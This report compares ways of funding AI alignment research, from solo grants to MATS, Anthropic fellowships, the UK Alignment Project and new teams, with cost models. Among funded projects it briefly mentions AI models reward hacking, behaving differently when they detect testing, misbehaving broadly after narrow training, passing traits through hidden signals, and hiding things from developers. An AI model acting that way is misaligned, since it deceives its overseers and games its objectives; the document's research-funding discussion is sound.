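A team that received a grant to write software for checking the design of drug trials switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. Two of its members later worked at Anthropic on a paper about the internal circuits of language models. The grant did not produce a lasting drug-trial project, but it helped form a team that did useful work elsewhere, a benefit that a funder would miss by counting only the promised output.

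The updates also show the limits of one generalist's knowledge. Alexander had lost track of a project to repeat new psychology experiments, although it had been running for years and had finished 11 replications. When a startup trying to make eggs and sperm from other cells reported technical progress, the only evaluator he trusted to understand it had recently founded a competitor.

Even so, the three-year follow-up gives outsiders more information than they have about most LTFF grants. Sempere kept most of his evaluations of early LTFF grants private, while the follow-up needed only a form, some reminders and grantees who agreed to publication. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested also asking rejected applicants whether they had made progress without the money. The Pioneer Award's experience suggests that many of them would have made progress anyway.

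### An affiliation without a salary: the Ronin Institute

The Ronin Institute mostly offered its members an affiliation and a community of other scholars rather than money, whereas alignment grants fund people without giving them an institution. Jon Wilkins founded it in New Jersey in 2012 to support independent scholars, according to PrivacyTools' *Ronin Institute*. Members could put the affiliation on their papers, but they generally had to earn a living elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Broadening the Knowledge Economy through Independent Scholarship* presents this as an advantage, because people can fit research around other work and don't face academic pressure to publish.

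The institute could also receive grants for its members. PDM (2025), in *RI grant funding, summary financials and closing accounts*, collected examples, including grants from the US National Science Foundation. So an independent scholar could sometimes win public research money if an institute handled the grant. PDM added that, with few exceptions, volunteers received no grants or salaries.

The arrangement lasted 12 years. According to RIIS 2.0, a successor organization, the institute filed to dissolve in September 2024. Former members then had to find another affiliation or go without one. The successor began in California in April 2025, according to its announcements page. In *Our Vision*, RIIS 2.0 promises affiliation, community, collaboration and help with sharing research, but no income.

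Nobody seems to have measured whether joining Ronin improved anyone's research. Its closure shows why someone who depends on a small institute to receive a grant should find out beforehand what would happen to the money if the institute closed.

### What unaffiliated authors publish

Two studies of academic papers give very different impressions of people who work without an institution. ElSabry (2017), in *Unaffiliated Researchers*, found 217 publications whose authors all called themselves independent researchers. Nobody had cited 64% of them. Excluding one paper with 484 citations, the publications averaged about 1.6 citations each. None of the 217 mentioned any funding.

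Lund, Shamsi and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Researchers*, found 3,357 publications with at least one unaffiliated author, and these averaged 19 citations each.

Much of the difference probably comes from who else worked on the papers. Papers in the larger study had nearly six authors on average, and only 18% had a single author. One was a worldwide study of mortality, the kind of project that can have hundreds of authors and thousands of citations. In addition, many of the unaffiliated authors were dentists or doctors in private practice, who had patients, equipment and professional training. About a fifth of the papers were on dentistry and related medicine.

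The 64% figure makes solo work look worse than it is. ElSabry searched in February 2016, and 50 of the 217 publications had come out in 2015, so those 50 had had little time to attract citations. Neither study would count a post on LessWrong, where many alignment grantees published.

If preliminary work on the humanities and social sciences applies more widely, few of these authors had spent their whole careers outside institutions. Leiden Madtrics' *Independent researchers* reports that many people who publish as independents started at a research organization, and that some move back and forth. "Independent" often describes a period in someone's career, as it does in alignment.

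### Which findings apply to alignment grants?

The table compares these programs with the LTFF's grants to individuals.

| Program | Stage at selection | Length | Affiliation | Conditions | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI investigators | Proven independent scientists | 5 years, usually renewed | University or institute post and laboratory | Review of best work, with expert feedback | More highly cited papers and more flops than similar scientists |
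| NIH Pioneer Award | Established scientists | 5 years | Mostly leading institutions | Half of working time on the research | Higher expert ratings, but fewer papers per dollar |
| MacArthur Fellowship | Any, after exceptional work | 5 years | Not required | None | Slightly more papers, no clear change in total citations |
| Emergent Ventures | Any | Varies | Not required | Few | No systematic evaluation |
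| ACX Grants | Any | Varies | Not required | Requests for updates | Public accounts of individual projects |
| Ronin Institute | Independent scholars | Continuing membership | The institute itself | Membership rules | None |
| LTFF alignment grants | Beginners to established researchers | Usually 6–12 months | Often none | Progress report | No broad evaluation |

The 97% increase in top papers doesn't transfer to alignment. If HHMI caused the increase, it did so by funding experienced scientists with full laboratories and hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. None of the programs with strong evidence gave long, flexible funding to beginners, so their results don't support promising a newcomer five years of funding.

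The delay probably does apply to alignment research. If proven scientists with laboratories needed four or five years to show the benefits of freedom, a funder can't expect to see them from an alignment theorist after five months, when the application for a second grant is due. The funder can judge by then how the person works and thinks, but not whether a risky agenda will succeed. For the few researchers with records like Alexander Turner's or John Wentworth's, this is a good argument for multi-year grants with a lenient first review.

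HHMI's two-year wind-down, which equals 40% of a five-year appointment, is also a useful precedent for tapering off payments. The same share of a six-month stipend would be about ten weeks, enough time to look for a job. The wind-down was one of the features that made failure less frightening, though the HHMI study can't show how much it contributed.

HHMI gave its investigators both more freedom and more expert criticism than NIH did. The investigators defended their work in front of leading scientists and met every year to discuss it. Alignment funders copied the freedom but mostly left grantees to find their own critics. The success of HHMI's investigators is therefore poor evidence that researchers do well when left alone.

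The survey of unsuccessful applicants is the easiest method to copy. EA Funds could still send one to the hundreds of applicants the LTFF turned down.

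## How has the path changed as alignment research became experimental?

The biologists HHMI funded needed laboratories, while an alignment theorist in 2019 needed little more than a laptop, time to read and somewhere to publish. That difference has narrowed because researchers can now experiment on capable AI models instead of reasoning about systems that nobody had built yet. These experiments require computing power, access to a suitable model, engineering skill and colleagues who can spot a bad design, none of which a stipend for living costs provides.

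The projects Anthropic offers its research fellows are typical of the newer work. Some fellows deliberately train misaligned models to learn how misalignment might arise. Others study what happens inside a model, or test whether safety measures hold up when someone tries to defeat them. MATS still has a theory track, but it is now one of seven.

Even mathematical ideas now often need experiments to test them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimizers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague developed an alternative whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, which could make training easier to predict and steer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is supporting a test of the method at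 a meaningful scale, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A theorist could have derived the equations at home, but testing whether they matter for modern AI systems takes a lot of computing.

### What one experiment costs

The choice of model limits the questions an outside researcher can study. Anyone can download an open model, retrain it and record its internal activity. With a commercial model, outsiders can usually only send prompts and read the answers, which is enough to test its behavior but not to see what produced it. Normally, only a company's staff and people it invites can study its unreleased models.

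Computing costs vary even more than access does. Manifund's list of recent grants gives only totals, so the budget below is an illustration. The pay is based on one of those grants, which was $20,000 for three months of full-time work on Inspect, an open-source tool for testing AI models. That is about $6,700 a month, the same as the median rate for the LTFF's research grants in 2022 and early 2023. The computing prices are assumptions.

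Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a model to give bad answers on one subject makes it behave badly on others. The experiment has three steps:

1. Prepare four sets of training data and train five copies of the model on each, since a single result could be a fluke. This takes 20 training runs.
2. Ask each copy 500 questions about unrelated subjects.
3. Pay a commercial AI model one cent to grade each of the 10,000 answers.

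Experiments rarely work the first time, so the budget covers five runs of the whole procedure, at an assumed price of $3 an hour to rent a suitable chip.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Each training run | 1 chip for 4 hours | 8 chips for 24 hours |
| All 100 training runs | $1,200 | $57,600 |
| Grading | $500 | $500 |
| Three months' pay | $20,100 | $20,100 |
| Total | $21,800 | $78,200 |
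| Computing and grading as a share of the total | 8% | 74% |

A researcher on an ordinary stipend could just about pay for the computing the small model needs. The large model costs more than twice the LTFF's median research grant of $35,000 and takes more engineering skill to run.

### Mentored programs

Several programs now provide money, computing power and a mentor together, and they probably attract many people who would once have applied for a grant alone. MATS has grown the most. *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors in its first full-scale program. Four years later, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *Summer 2026*, which would lower the number of fellows per mentor from more than four to just over one.

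In autumn 2026 MATS began running three programs a year. If each were as large as the summer one, MATS would be supporting an average of nearly 80 people at a time, not counting those who stay on afterwards. The LTFF was supporting about 50 in 2022 and early 2023. The MATS figure is slightly too high for this comparison, because some of its fellows work on policy or biosecurity.

The table gives the terms that MATS and Anthropic have announced for their fellowships, and for two newer residencies aimed at more experienced people.

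| Program | Length | Places | Pay | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | Not given | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | Not given | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Up to 30 a year | Not given | Not given |
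| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | Not given | $350,000–500,000 a year, pro rata | Amount not given |

MATS may spend over $40,000 on computing in 12 weeks for a technical fellow on its winter program, more than the LTFF's median research grant provided for all expenses. An Anthropic fellow costs about $127,000 for four months, and nearly half of that is for computing. The same amount would have supported an independent researcher for a year and a half at the LTFF's average price for research in 2022 and early 2023.

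MATS fellows once needed outside grants to continue their work after the main program. MATS now offers extensions of 6–12 months at $7,680 a month, with a mentor and more computing, and over 80% of the fellows who apply are accepted. For these fellows, a grant to work alone is no longer the obvious next step.

### What applicants give up

A fellow gets much less freedom than a grantee. At MATS, applicants choose among "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, and the mentors rank the applicants they want. Anthropic's fellows work on projects that match the company's research priorities. So someone with an unusual agenda needs to find a mentor who already likes it, which is hardest for the kind of person John Wentworth wanted to recruit in 2021.

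Applying also takes longer than it did at the LTFF. MATS asks for two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, and applicants who reach the later stages of its empirical track take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Mentors often add their own interviews and tests. Applications for the winter program closed on September 6, 2026, offers went out in November, and the work starts on January 19.

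Anthropic's fellows must also already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, because the company doesn't sponsor visas for them. MATS helps with US exchange visas and occasionally accepts people who work remotely.

Many fellows will think this is a good trade. Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in earlier groups produced papers and over 40% received full-time job offers from the company. Anthropic selected these people carefully, so the figures don't show how much the program improved their chances. The prospect of a job may also be bad for the field, because a fellow who hopes to work at Anthropic has some reason not to spend four months on research that would embarrass the company. A grantee with no such hopes is freer to do that research.

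The new MATS Residency tries to give experienced people more independence. Residents own their ideas and choose their agendas, and MATS provides research and operational support. The program has three tracks:

- **Bridge** is for experienced researchers moving into AI safety from another field, and for MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a leading AI company.
- **Anchor** is a two-year staff position for people who want to develop their own agenda without doing a doctorate.
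- **Incubation** is for people starting a new research agenda or organization.

This is close to what the LTFF gave its strongest grantees, with better support and up to four times the usual grant length. Residents receive four to eight weeks of transition support at the end, although MATS's announcement doesn't specify whether that includes pay. MATS welcomes people whose best work is unpublished or who lack academic credentials, but expects them to already have a substantial body of work. The Bridge track explicitly excludes people who are new to research. With 30 places a year, it can replace only a small part of what the LTFF did.

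### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the largest new source of money for alignment research outside the AI companies. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with governments, companies and philanthropic funders. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026, so about one application in 13 succeeded. The winners came from eight countries, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

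UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports a first round of over £27 million for more than 60 projects, or about £450,000 (around $600,000) each. That is about 16 times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in 2022 and early 2023.

People without an institution could apply, but the rules were confusing. The main eligibility section of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires applicants to be affiliated with an organization, which it defines as having an employment contract there. Doctoral students without such a contract could not lead a project. But in answers added after a public webinar, officials welcomed independent researchers and said the Alignment Project would usually pair them with an organization to receive and manage the grant. UK AISI's *How to apply* also lists independent teams as eligible.

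It is unclear how many of the 60 winners had no institutional affiliation when they applied. The three projects UK AISI described in its announcement came from the nonprofit LawZero, from economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere, and from Stanford. An independent winner might be listed under the organization that manages the grant, so counting independents from the list of awards could give too low a number.

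Several of the terms suited institutions better than individuals:

- Grants normally started at £50,000 and did not cover training, so the project could not replace upskilling grants.
- UK AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after the recipient had reported on agreed milestones. A university can easily wait for the money, but someone living on savings may not be able to.
- The funding agreement was with the host organization. If a university researcher moved to another university, the agreement ended.

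Other terms would have helped someone working alone. Most projects were to last 6–24 months, longer than a typical LTFF grant. Each shortlisted applicant spent several weeks working on the proposal with a research sponsor from UK AISI, who did not sit on the panel that judged it. Funded researchers could get computing credits and typically had monthly calls with their sponsor. The LTFF never had the staff to give independent researchers such regular contact with an informed outsider.

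This route has closed, at least for now. In February, UK AISI expected to open a second round in summer 2026. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer more academic grants. If those grants require a university post, independent researchers won't benefit.

### What one person can still do

Theory is still the cheapest kind of alignment research to do alone, and the Alignment Project had no preference between theory and experiments. But independent theorists now have more competition. One of the Alignment Project's awards went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues, who are applying the mathematics of incentives and information to AI systems. For example, they will study whether deliberately making an AI system forget things, which isn't possible with a person, gives designers new ways to shape its behavior.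 When Wentworth started, few professors of their standing worked on alignment, so a newcomer could more easily find a neglected question.

Manifund's regrantors still fund theory on a smaller scale. In May 2025, Gavin Leech gave $10,000 to a project on virtue-ethical rationality and how training shapes AI systems. Other grants from 2025 and 2026 went to experiments and tools that one person could plausibly handle, although some recipients may be small teams.

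| Project | Type | Regrants | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing ways to measure whether a model knows it is being tested | Experiment | $3,000 | August 2025 |
| "Fund thebes' model tinkering" | Experiment | $21,000 | November 2025 |
| Changing training to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted | Experiment | $8,000 | March 2026 |
| Awareness and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more widely | Experiment | $7,000 | May 2026 |
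| TransformerLens, software for examining the inside of language models | Tool | $18,000 | July–August 2025 |
| SAE Lens and related software | Tool | $7,000 | August 2025 |

A $7,000 grant pays for one month of work at $6,700 a month, and almost no computing. Most of these recipients probably had another income, or needed the money only for computing. The grants show that small experiments are affordable, but not that a researcher can live on grants of this size.

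A small grant can also build on work from a much better-funded program. Anthropic fellows helped discover subliminal learning, in which one language model passes behavioral traits to another through hidden signals in training data. In May 2026 Neel Nanda gave $19,000 to a subliminal learning project that seems to have come from the group he mentors at MATS. Once a team has published a surprising result, other researchers can look for its limits without paying for the work that led to it.

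Building open-source tools may be the best use of a solo engineer's time. An experiment on one model becomes less interesting when a better model comes out, but other researchers can keep using a tool as long as someone maintains it. Building tools can also advance an engineer's career, as it did Joseph Bloom's. Funders can easily neglect maintenance, which is presumably why three regrantors provided bridge funding for TransformerLens.

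### Do private models make outside research less relevant?

The main advantages AI companies have over outsiders are that they can experiment on models nobody else has and change how those models are trained. A warning sign that works in a small open model might not appear in a much more capable one, and an independent researcher may have no way to check. Even a good safety method helps only if a company adopts it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that much of the necessary safety work has to be closely integrated with building and deploying models, and that outsiders often have difficulty doing research that requires frontier models and a lot of computing.

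Anthropic says in its recruitment material that it expects the most important AI research to be "big science", done by one cohesive team on a few large projects, and that it prefers this to work on "smaller and more specific puzzles". If that is right, an independent researcher with a $20,000 grant is working at too small a scale to do the most important research.

Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces. The company evidently thinks that people can do valuable safety research without its private models if they have good mentors and $15,000 a month for computing. For a lot of empirical work, independent researchers mainly lack money and advice, and a funder can supply both. Lack of access to private models is a more serious disadvantage for questions about the newest models themselves, such as whether a particular one is hiding something from its developers.

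OpenAI also made a positive case for outside research when it gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). It argued that companies have no special advantage in many kinds of research, and that outsiders can explore theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans. Its strongest argument was that the leading companies rely on similar methods, so if those methods stop working as AI systems become more capable, the field will need ideas that didn't depend on them.

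This argument supports funding people with different assumptions, whether or not they work alone. By "independent" OpenAI means outside the leading AI companies, so a Stanford professor with a large group qualifies. OpenAI benefits from appearing to support its critics, but it had no influence over which projects received its money, and the argument is sound whatever OpenAI's motive. The argument is most persuasive for conceptual work. Someone who spends a grant on a slightly smaller version of an experiment a company is already running adds little variety.

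### Can AI agents replace missing colleagues?

AI agents can now do much of the programming that used to hold independent researchers back. This cuts the cost of a small experiment by a larger percentage than that of a large one. If agents reduced the labor in the earlier example from three months to one, the small version would cost $8,400 instead of $21,800, a saving of 61%. The large version would still cost $64,800, a saving of only 17%, because the chip rental would stay the same. Both figures leave out the cost of the agents. Agents therefore make solo work on small models more attractive, but they don't close the gap with a well-funded laboratory.

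Besides writing code, a colleague with a stake in the project would probably question a surprisingly good result that a tired researcher near the end of a grant may want to believe. A second agent could repeat the experiment without seeing the first one's conclusions. This would catch a coding error or a lucky run, but not a badly chosen research question. In the example above, one complete repetition would cost $340 for the small model and about $11,600 for the large one, so independent researchers can afford this check mainly when the experiments are small.

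Choosing which questions to study may soon be the scarcest research skill. When Anthropic opened its residency to senior people from other technical fields in November 2026, it argued that, as models improve, AI research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing. It offered residents roughly two to two and a half times its fellows' rate of pay and did not require a machine learning background. A four-month fellowship for philosophers, economists, lawyers and other experts pays similar rates, according to Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*.

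If Anthropic is right, agents help experienced researchers with neglected ideas more than they help beginners. An experienced researcher can leave the programming to agents and concentrate on deciding what to test. A beginner could once use a six-month upskilling grant to learn to write the code, as Jay Bailey did, and offer that skill to an employer. Those six months would now be better spent designing small experiments, predicting the results and having an experienced researcher criticize the designs and predictions.

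## Should funders back individuals or organizations?

A donor with $1 million for alignment research could pay ten people to work alone for a year, or fund one small team with a leader, an office and a payroll. Most people who argue for either choice want funders to make small first grants, but they disagree about what those grants are for.

### The case for individuals

In late 2024, Linchuan Zhang gave detailed reasons for donors to keep supporting the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Most large funders made no grants below a few hundred thousand dollars, so a researcher who needed $40,000 had few places to apply. Others supported only established topics, opened applications only briefly, or avoided anything that might bring bad publicity. Zhang thought other funders often took 6 to 24 months to start funding a promising new area, if they were interested at all.

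Zhang also wanted some safety researchers to be independent of the AI companies, which pay for a large share of technical safety work. People who work at these companies, or hope to, have reasons not to criticize them. Many of the other big donors had investments in AI companies or friends among their leaders. Zhang didn't think the LTFF came close to balancing the companies' influence, but he preferred having one independent funder to having none.

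This is a good argument for money that doesn't come from AI companies, but a weaker one for working alone, since a nonprofit institute with the same donors would be just as free.

Diversity of ideas is a better reason to fund individuals. Independent researchers can each follow their own agenda, including some that no employer would choose. John Wentworth's is the standard example. Bergal and colleagues listed his $50,000 grant among those that looked most exciting in late 2021.

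Short grants are also a cheap way to find out who is good at research. Suppose half of all newcomers turn out to be productive and a funder can support ten people at a time. If it commits to the same ten for a year, it gets five person-years of productive work. If it instead funds ten people for six months, then keeps the five who did well and replaces the others, it gets about 6.25. An employer would find it much harder to replace half its staff every six months. But the gain depends on recognizing productive people after a few months, which is often impossible in theoretical work.

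Zhang was coming to favor more structured support. He thought that being a grantee could be quite a poor experience, and that trainees probably benefited a lot from mentorship and an organization around them. He expected the LTFF to fund fewer beginners and more people who had already trained or had successful careers elsewhere. In a typical MATS group, more than two-thirds of participants applied to the fund.

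### The case for organizations

Lowe Lundin launched the LTFF's successor in August 2026, arguing that the field has too few organizations to put large donations to use. He expects reliable early money to persuade more people to start one, because most who consider it have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job.

Lundin and Zhang would both approve of funding a person who spends six months testing an idea for a new institute, but they would probably disagree about funding a theorist who wants to work alone for five years.

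Soon after founding Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn argued more directly against relying on solo work. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), he called independent research "a band-aid to a much bigger problem". He had just read the applications for Apollo's first jobs and thought the people he couldn't hire could fill a handful of new organizations. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low end includes only people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high end adds those who would need up to half a year and good mentorship.

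In Hobbhahn's experience, almost nobody with a family or an established career would risk living on grants. A field that offers mainly short grants therefore loses experienced engineers who would accept an ordinary job. Women also seemed less willing than men to take the risk, though Hobbhahn stressed that this impression was anecdotal.

He also thought funders had little to lose, because even if more than half of the new organizations failed, their staff would have learned something and could join the ones that survived. He wanted funders to advertise a "starter package" of $100,000–300,000 per person for a year, for groups of up to five, to cover pay, computing, food and office space.

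Hobbhahn admitted that he was biased and had no solid method for estimating the talent gap. Rejected applicants show that people want jobs, but not that anyone is available to lead them. He replied that people can learn to lead research by doing it, and that a new group could spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work while developing its own ideas.

One reader objected to this reply because new groups that start by copying existing work will add people to the topics that already have the most. The reader thought Hobbhahn had left out the option of spending time understanding the problem more deeply and looking for new approaches. A grant to an individual can pay for that time, which a leader with four salaries to cover may find hard to justify.

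Donors could also pay existing organizations to expand, since they already have managers and accountants. Another reader favored this until asking people at several safety organizations why they didn't hire more staff. The reader concluded that growth is harder than it looks. Large groups take more effort to coordinate and longer to change direction, and one team's mistake can damage the reputation of all the others.

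### What $1 million buys

The table compares ten people working alone for a year with a new team of five researchers, one of whom leads it. Some of the assumptions have a source:

- Each grant to an individual takes 12 hours of a grantmaker's time, based on the LTFF's roughly 2,900 staff hours for 250 grants a year. This includes time spent on rejected applications.
- The team's grant takes 80 hours, about what Giving What We Can spent on each organization it evaluated.
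- Moving the money costs 3%, the platform fee at Lightcone Commons.
- The stipend is about 70% of a $120,000 industry salary, in line with the LTFF's usual rule.

The other numbers are guesses. They include $100 an hour for grantmakers, 25% on top of salaries for payroll tax and benefits, and $10,000 per researcher for computing and equipment.

| | Ten solo researchers | Team of five |
|---|---|---|
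| Grantmakers' time | $24,000 (two six-month grants each) | $8,000 (one grant) |
| Payment fee | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Researchers' pay and benefits | $846,000 (ten at $84,600) | $600,000 (four at $150,000) |
| Research lead | none | $185,000 |
| Half-time operations manager | none | $50,000 |
| Computing and equipment | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Office, insurance and accounting | none | $77,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
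| Time spent on research | 9 years | 4.5 years |
| Cost per year of research | $111,000 | $222,000 |

The estimates of research time assume that solo researchers lose a tenth of their time to paperwork and grant applications, and that the team's leader spends half of theirs on management. The team costs $200,000 per researcher, in the middle of Hobbhahn's range.

On these numbers, a year of research costs half as much from individuals as from the team, but most of the saving comes from paying the individuals less. If each solo researcher received the same $150,000 in pay and benefits as the team's staff, the donor could afford only six, who would do about 5.4 years of research, 20% more than the team. Managers and offices therefore account for about a fifth of the difference, and lower pay accounts for the rest. A funder who thinks researchers deserve ordinary salaries should expect individuals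 to be only slightly cheaper.

The comparison also depends on how often each option fails. Suppose half of the solo researchers produce nothing useful, and the team has a 30% chance of breaking up or never finding a workable project. The donor can expect 4.5 useful years from the individuals and about 3.2 from the team, so a useful year from the team would have to be worth roughly 1.4 times as much as one from an individual to justify the team's cost. If the team also has a 50% chance of failing, it would have to be worth twice as much.

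The donor's risk is also very different. If the solo researchers' results don't depend on one another, the chance that all ten fail is only about 1 in 1,000. The team has a 30% chance of producing nothing except better-trained people. This difference matters a lot to a small donor who will make one grant, but much less to a fund that supports 30 teams.

### How much better would a team have to be?

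Comparing average output may be misleading if a few successes provide most of the value. One objection to Hobbhahn's proposal was that a handful of exceptional people will do most of the important work, and they already get jobs. He answered that nobody can reliably identify those people in advance, and that even they get more done with a team. If he is right, a team could be a better investment despite doing half as much research.

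A simple model shows how much better it would have to be. Suppose an ordinary year of research is worth $100,000 and a rare success is worth another $20 million. The individuals provide nine years of research and the team 4.5. Let *p* be the chance that a year of solo work produces a rare success, and let *m* be the number of times likelier a success is in a year of team research. The value of each option is then:

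- Individuals: 9 × ($100,000 + *p* × $20 million)
- Team: 4.5 × ($100,000 + *m* × *p* × $20 million)

The team is the better choice when *m* is greater than 2 + $100,000 ÷ (*p* × $20 million).

| Chance of a rare success per solo year | Value of individuals | Team, if no likelier to succeed | Team, if three times likelier | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.1 million | $0.5 million | $0.7 million | 7 times |
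| 1% | $2.7 million | $1.4 million | $3.2 million | 2.5 times |
| 5% | $9.9 million | $5.0 million | $14.0 million | 2.1 times |

When big successes are extremely rare, the donor is mostly buying ordinary research, and individuals supply more of it. A team that makes successes three times as likely is worth its higher price when they are more common. However common they are, the team has to at least double the chance of one, because it does only half as much research. The dollar values are invented, and raising the value of a success favors teams just as raising its chance does.

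Nobody seems to have measured whether alignment teams improve the chance of a major success. Working in a team should help because colleagues catch each other's mistakes. But a team usually shares one agenda, so if that agenda is wrong, everyone on the team may waste their time.

A second model includes the risk that an agenda is wrong. Suppose one agenda in 20 is right, and a solo researcher with the right agenda has a 20% chance of making it work. Ten individuals with ten different agendas then produce 0.1 successes on average (10 × 5% × 20%). A single team with one agenda produces at most 0.05, even if it always succeeds when its agenda is right. The individuals do at least twice as well here because good ideas are scarce and they try ten of them. But if a solo researcher's chance with the right agenda is only 2%, the individuals produce 0.01 successes, while a team with a 50% chance produces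 0.025.

The answer therefore probably varies by type of research. A theorist with the right idea may be able to develop it alone, and funders can't tell in advance which idea is right, so they should back several people. But one person may have almost no chance of succeeding with an experiment that needs expensive training runs and several engineers, however good the idea is. The second model also doesn't account for a team's ability to abandon a bad agenda, though changing direction is harder once a group has hired people for a particular plan.

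### Between a solo grant and an organization

Funders can back individuals first and pay for an organization only if those individuals work well together. Hobbhahn recommended that groups of two to five people work together for half a year on independent funding, then either expand or disband with "no hard feelings". A donor with $1 million could fund three pairs for six months at $50,000 per person, then give the remaining $700,000 to the most promising pair. At Hobbhahn's middle figure of $200,000 per person, that would support a team of three or four for a year.

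Jesse Hoogland's team followed something like this path. Hobbhahn wrote in 2023 that he would have given its agenda more than $500,000 for a year if he had controlled that much money. Manifund's regrantors gave the team, which became Timaeus, much less to get started. Hobbhahn himself received grants and spent time at MATS before Apollo began. These are remembered successes, so they show that the path can work but not how often it does.

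One forum commenter, responding to worries that independent researchers would never become senior, guessed that the best of them could lead teams after a year or two of working alone. Hoogland, Hobbhahn and Joseph Bloom became leaders fairly quickly, although all three had help from mentors or collaborators.

Incubators try to speed this up by introducing potential founders to one another. In a forum discussion titled *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI*, a commenter pointed to Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety research organizations, and to an earlier attempt by Nonlinear. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a newer program, a two-week course for co-founders in San Francisco. The organizers decided to launch it one week before it began, when they hadn't yet designed it. They got only five sign-ups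 in the first two days, three of them spam, but ended up with 30 participants and turned some strong candidates away. It will take much longer than two weeks to find out whether people who meet this way can run a research group together.

A host institution lets people keep their own agendas while sharing an office, staff and advice. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, does some of this at its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* invited applications for funding, office space, computing power or any combination, due by October 31, 2026. It favored projects whose members wanted to work at a hub in person.

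Hosting looks like good value if the advice is good. Suppose a donor spends the same $1 million but pays for a half-time research adviser ($92,500), a half-time operations manager ($50,000), and an office and administration ($100,000). The rest would fund seven or eight researchers at the solo stipends and computing budget from the first table. If sharing an operations manager halves the time they lose to paperwork, they do about seven years of research instead of nine. Their work would need to be only about 27% better to make up the difference, whereas the separate team's work had to be twice as good. That seems achievable if an informed adviser can spot a bad project in its first month, but a host that offers only desks would probably struggle to achieve it.

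Companies can provide part of this support too. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The maximum is five times the computing budget for each researcher in the comparison. The credits are most useful for research unrelated to the company's own conduct. Someone who wants to criticize Thinking Machines would do better to pay for computing with other money.

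An experienced independent researcher can also take on a junior one, as Wentworth did when the LTFF recommended $45,000 for an apprentice. With weekly half-day meetings, supervising two juniors would take about 10% of the senior researcher's time if they met together, or 20% if they met separately. The juniors get frequent criticism from someone who knows the subject, and the funder avoids paying for a management structure. Hobbhahn thought many fairly junior people could already mentor others, especially those who had managed people in another field, so mentoring need not depend on a few famous researchers.

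The arrangement's weakness is that it depends on the senior researcher. If that person loses funding, takes a job or supervises badly, the apprentice has no other manager to go to. Funders could reduce this risk by paying the apprentice directly and naming someone outside the project whom the apprentice can call. Direct payment would also make the apprentice freer to disagree with the supervisor, who wouldn't control their income.

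### What if money stops being scarce?

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the 80% of equity the company's seven founders promised to give away was worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many of the company's 5,300 employees have also become rich, and it matches their gifts of stock. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that some early hires could get three dollars for every dollar they gave, and that about half of all employees take part in donation matching.

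Much of this money won't reach alignment researchers soon, if at all. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, but it intends that fund for other kinds of giving and expects much of its AI safety work to continue inside the company. Independent researchers therefore probably have more to gain from the founders' and employees' donations than from the fund.

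Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated, in a widely quoted forecast, that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thought this could be far too high or far too low. Ransohoff assumed that donors would give away about 10% a year, but in earlier waves of new wealth the rate stayed at about 1–1.5%. At that rate, the $37 billion would fall to about $4–6 billion. If 1% of that went to alignment research, the field would still receive ten to fifteen times what the LTFF gave away in an average year.

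A fall in AI companies' share prices could also shrink the funding available. Austin Chen asked several people with relevant experience how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026), one of them reported an AI system's estimate of 10% and would have guessed a higher figure. Chen suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also had a lot of their wealth tied to AI, so the field's older donors might lose money at the same time as its new ones. New organizations would be especially vulnerable because they can't shrink as easily as a set of six-month grants. Funders who start organizations during a boom should give them enough reserves to survive its end.

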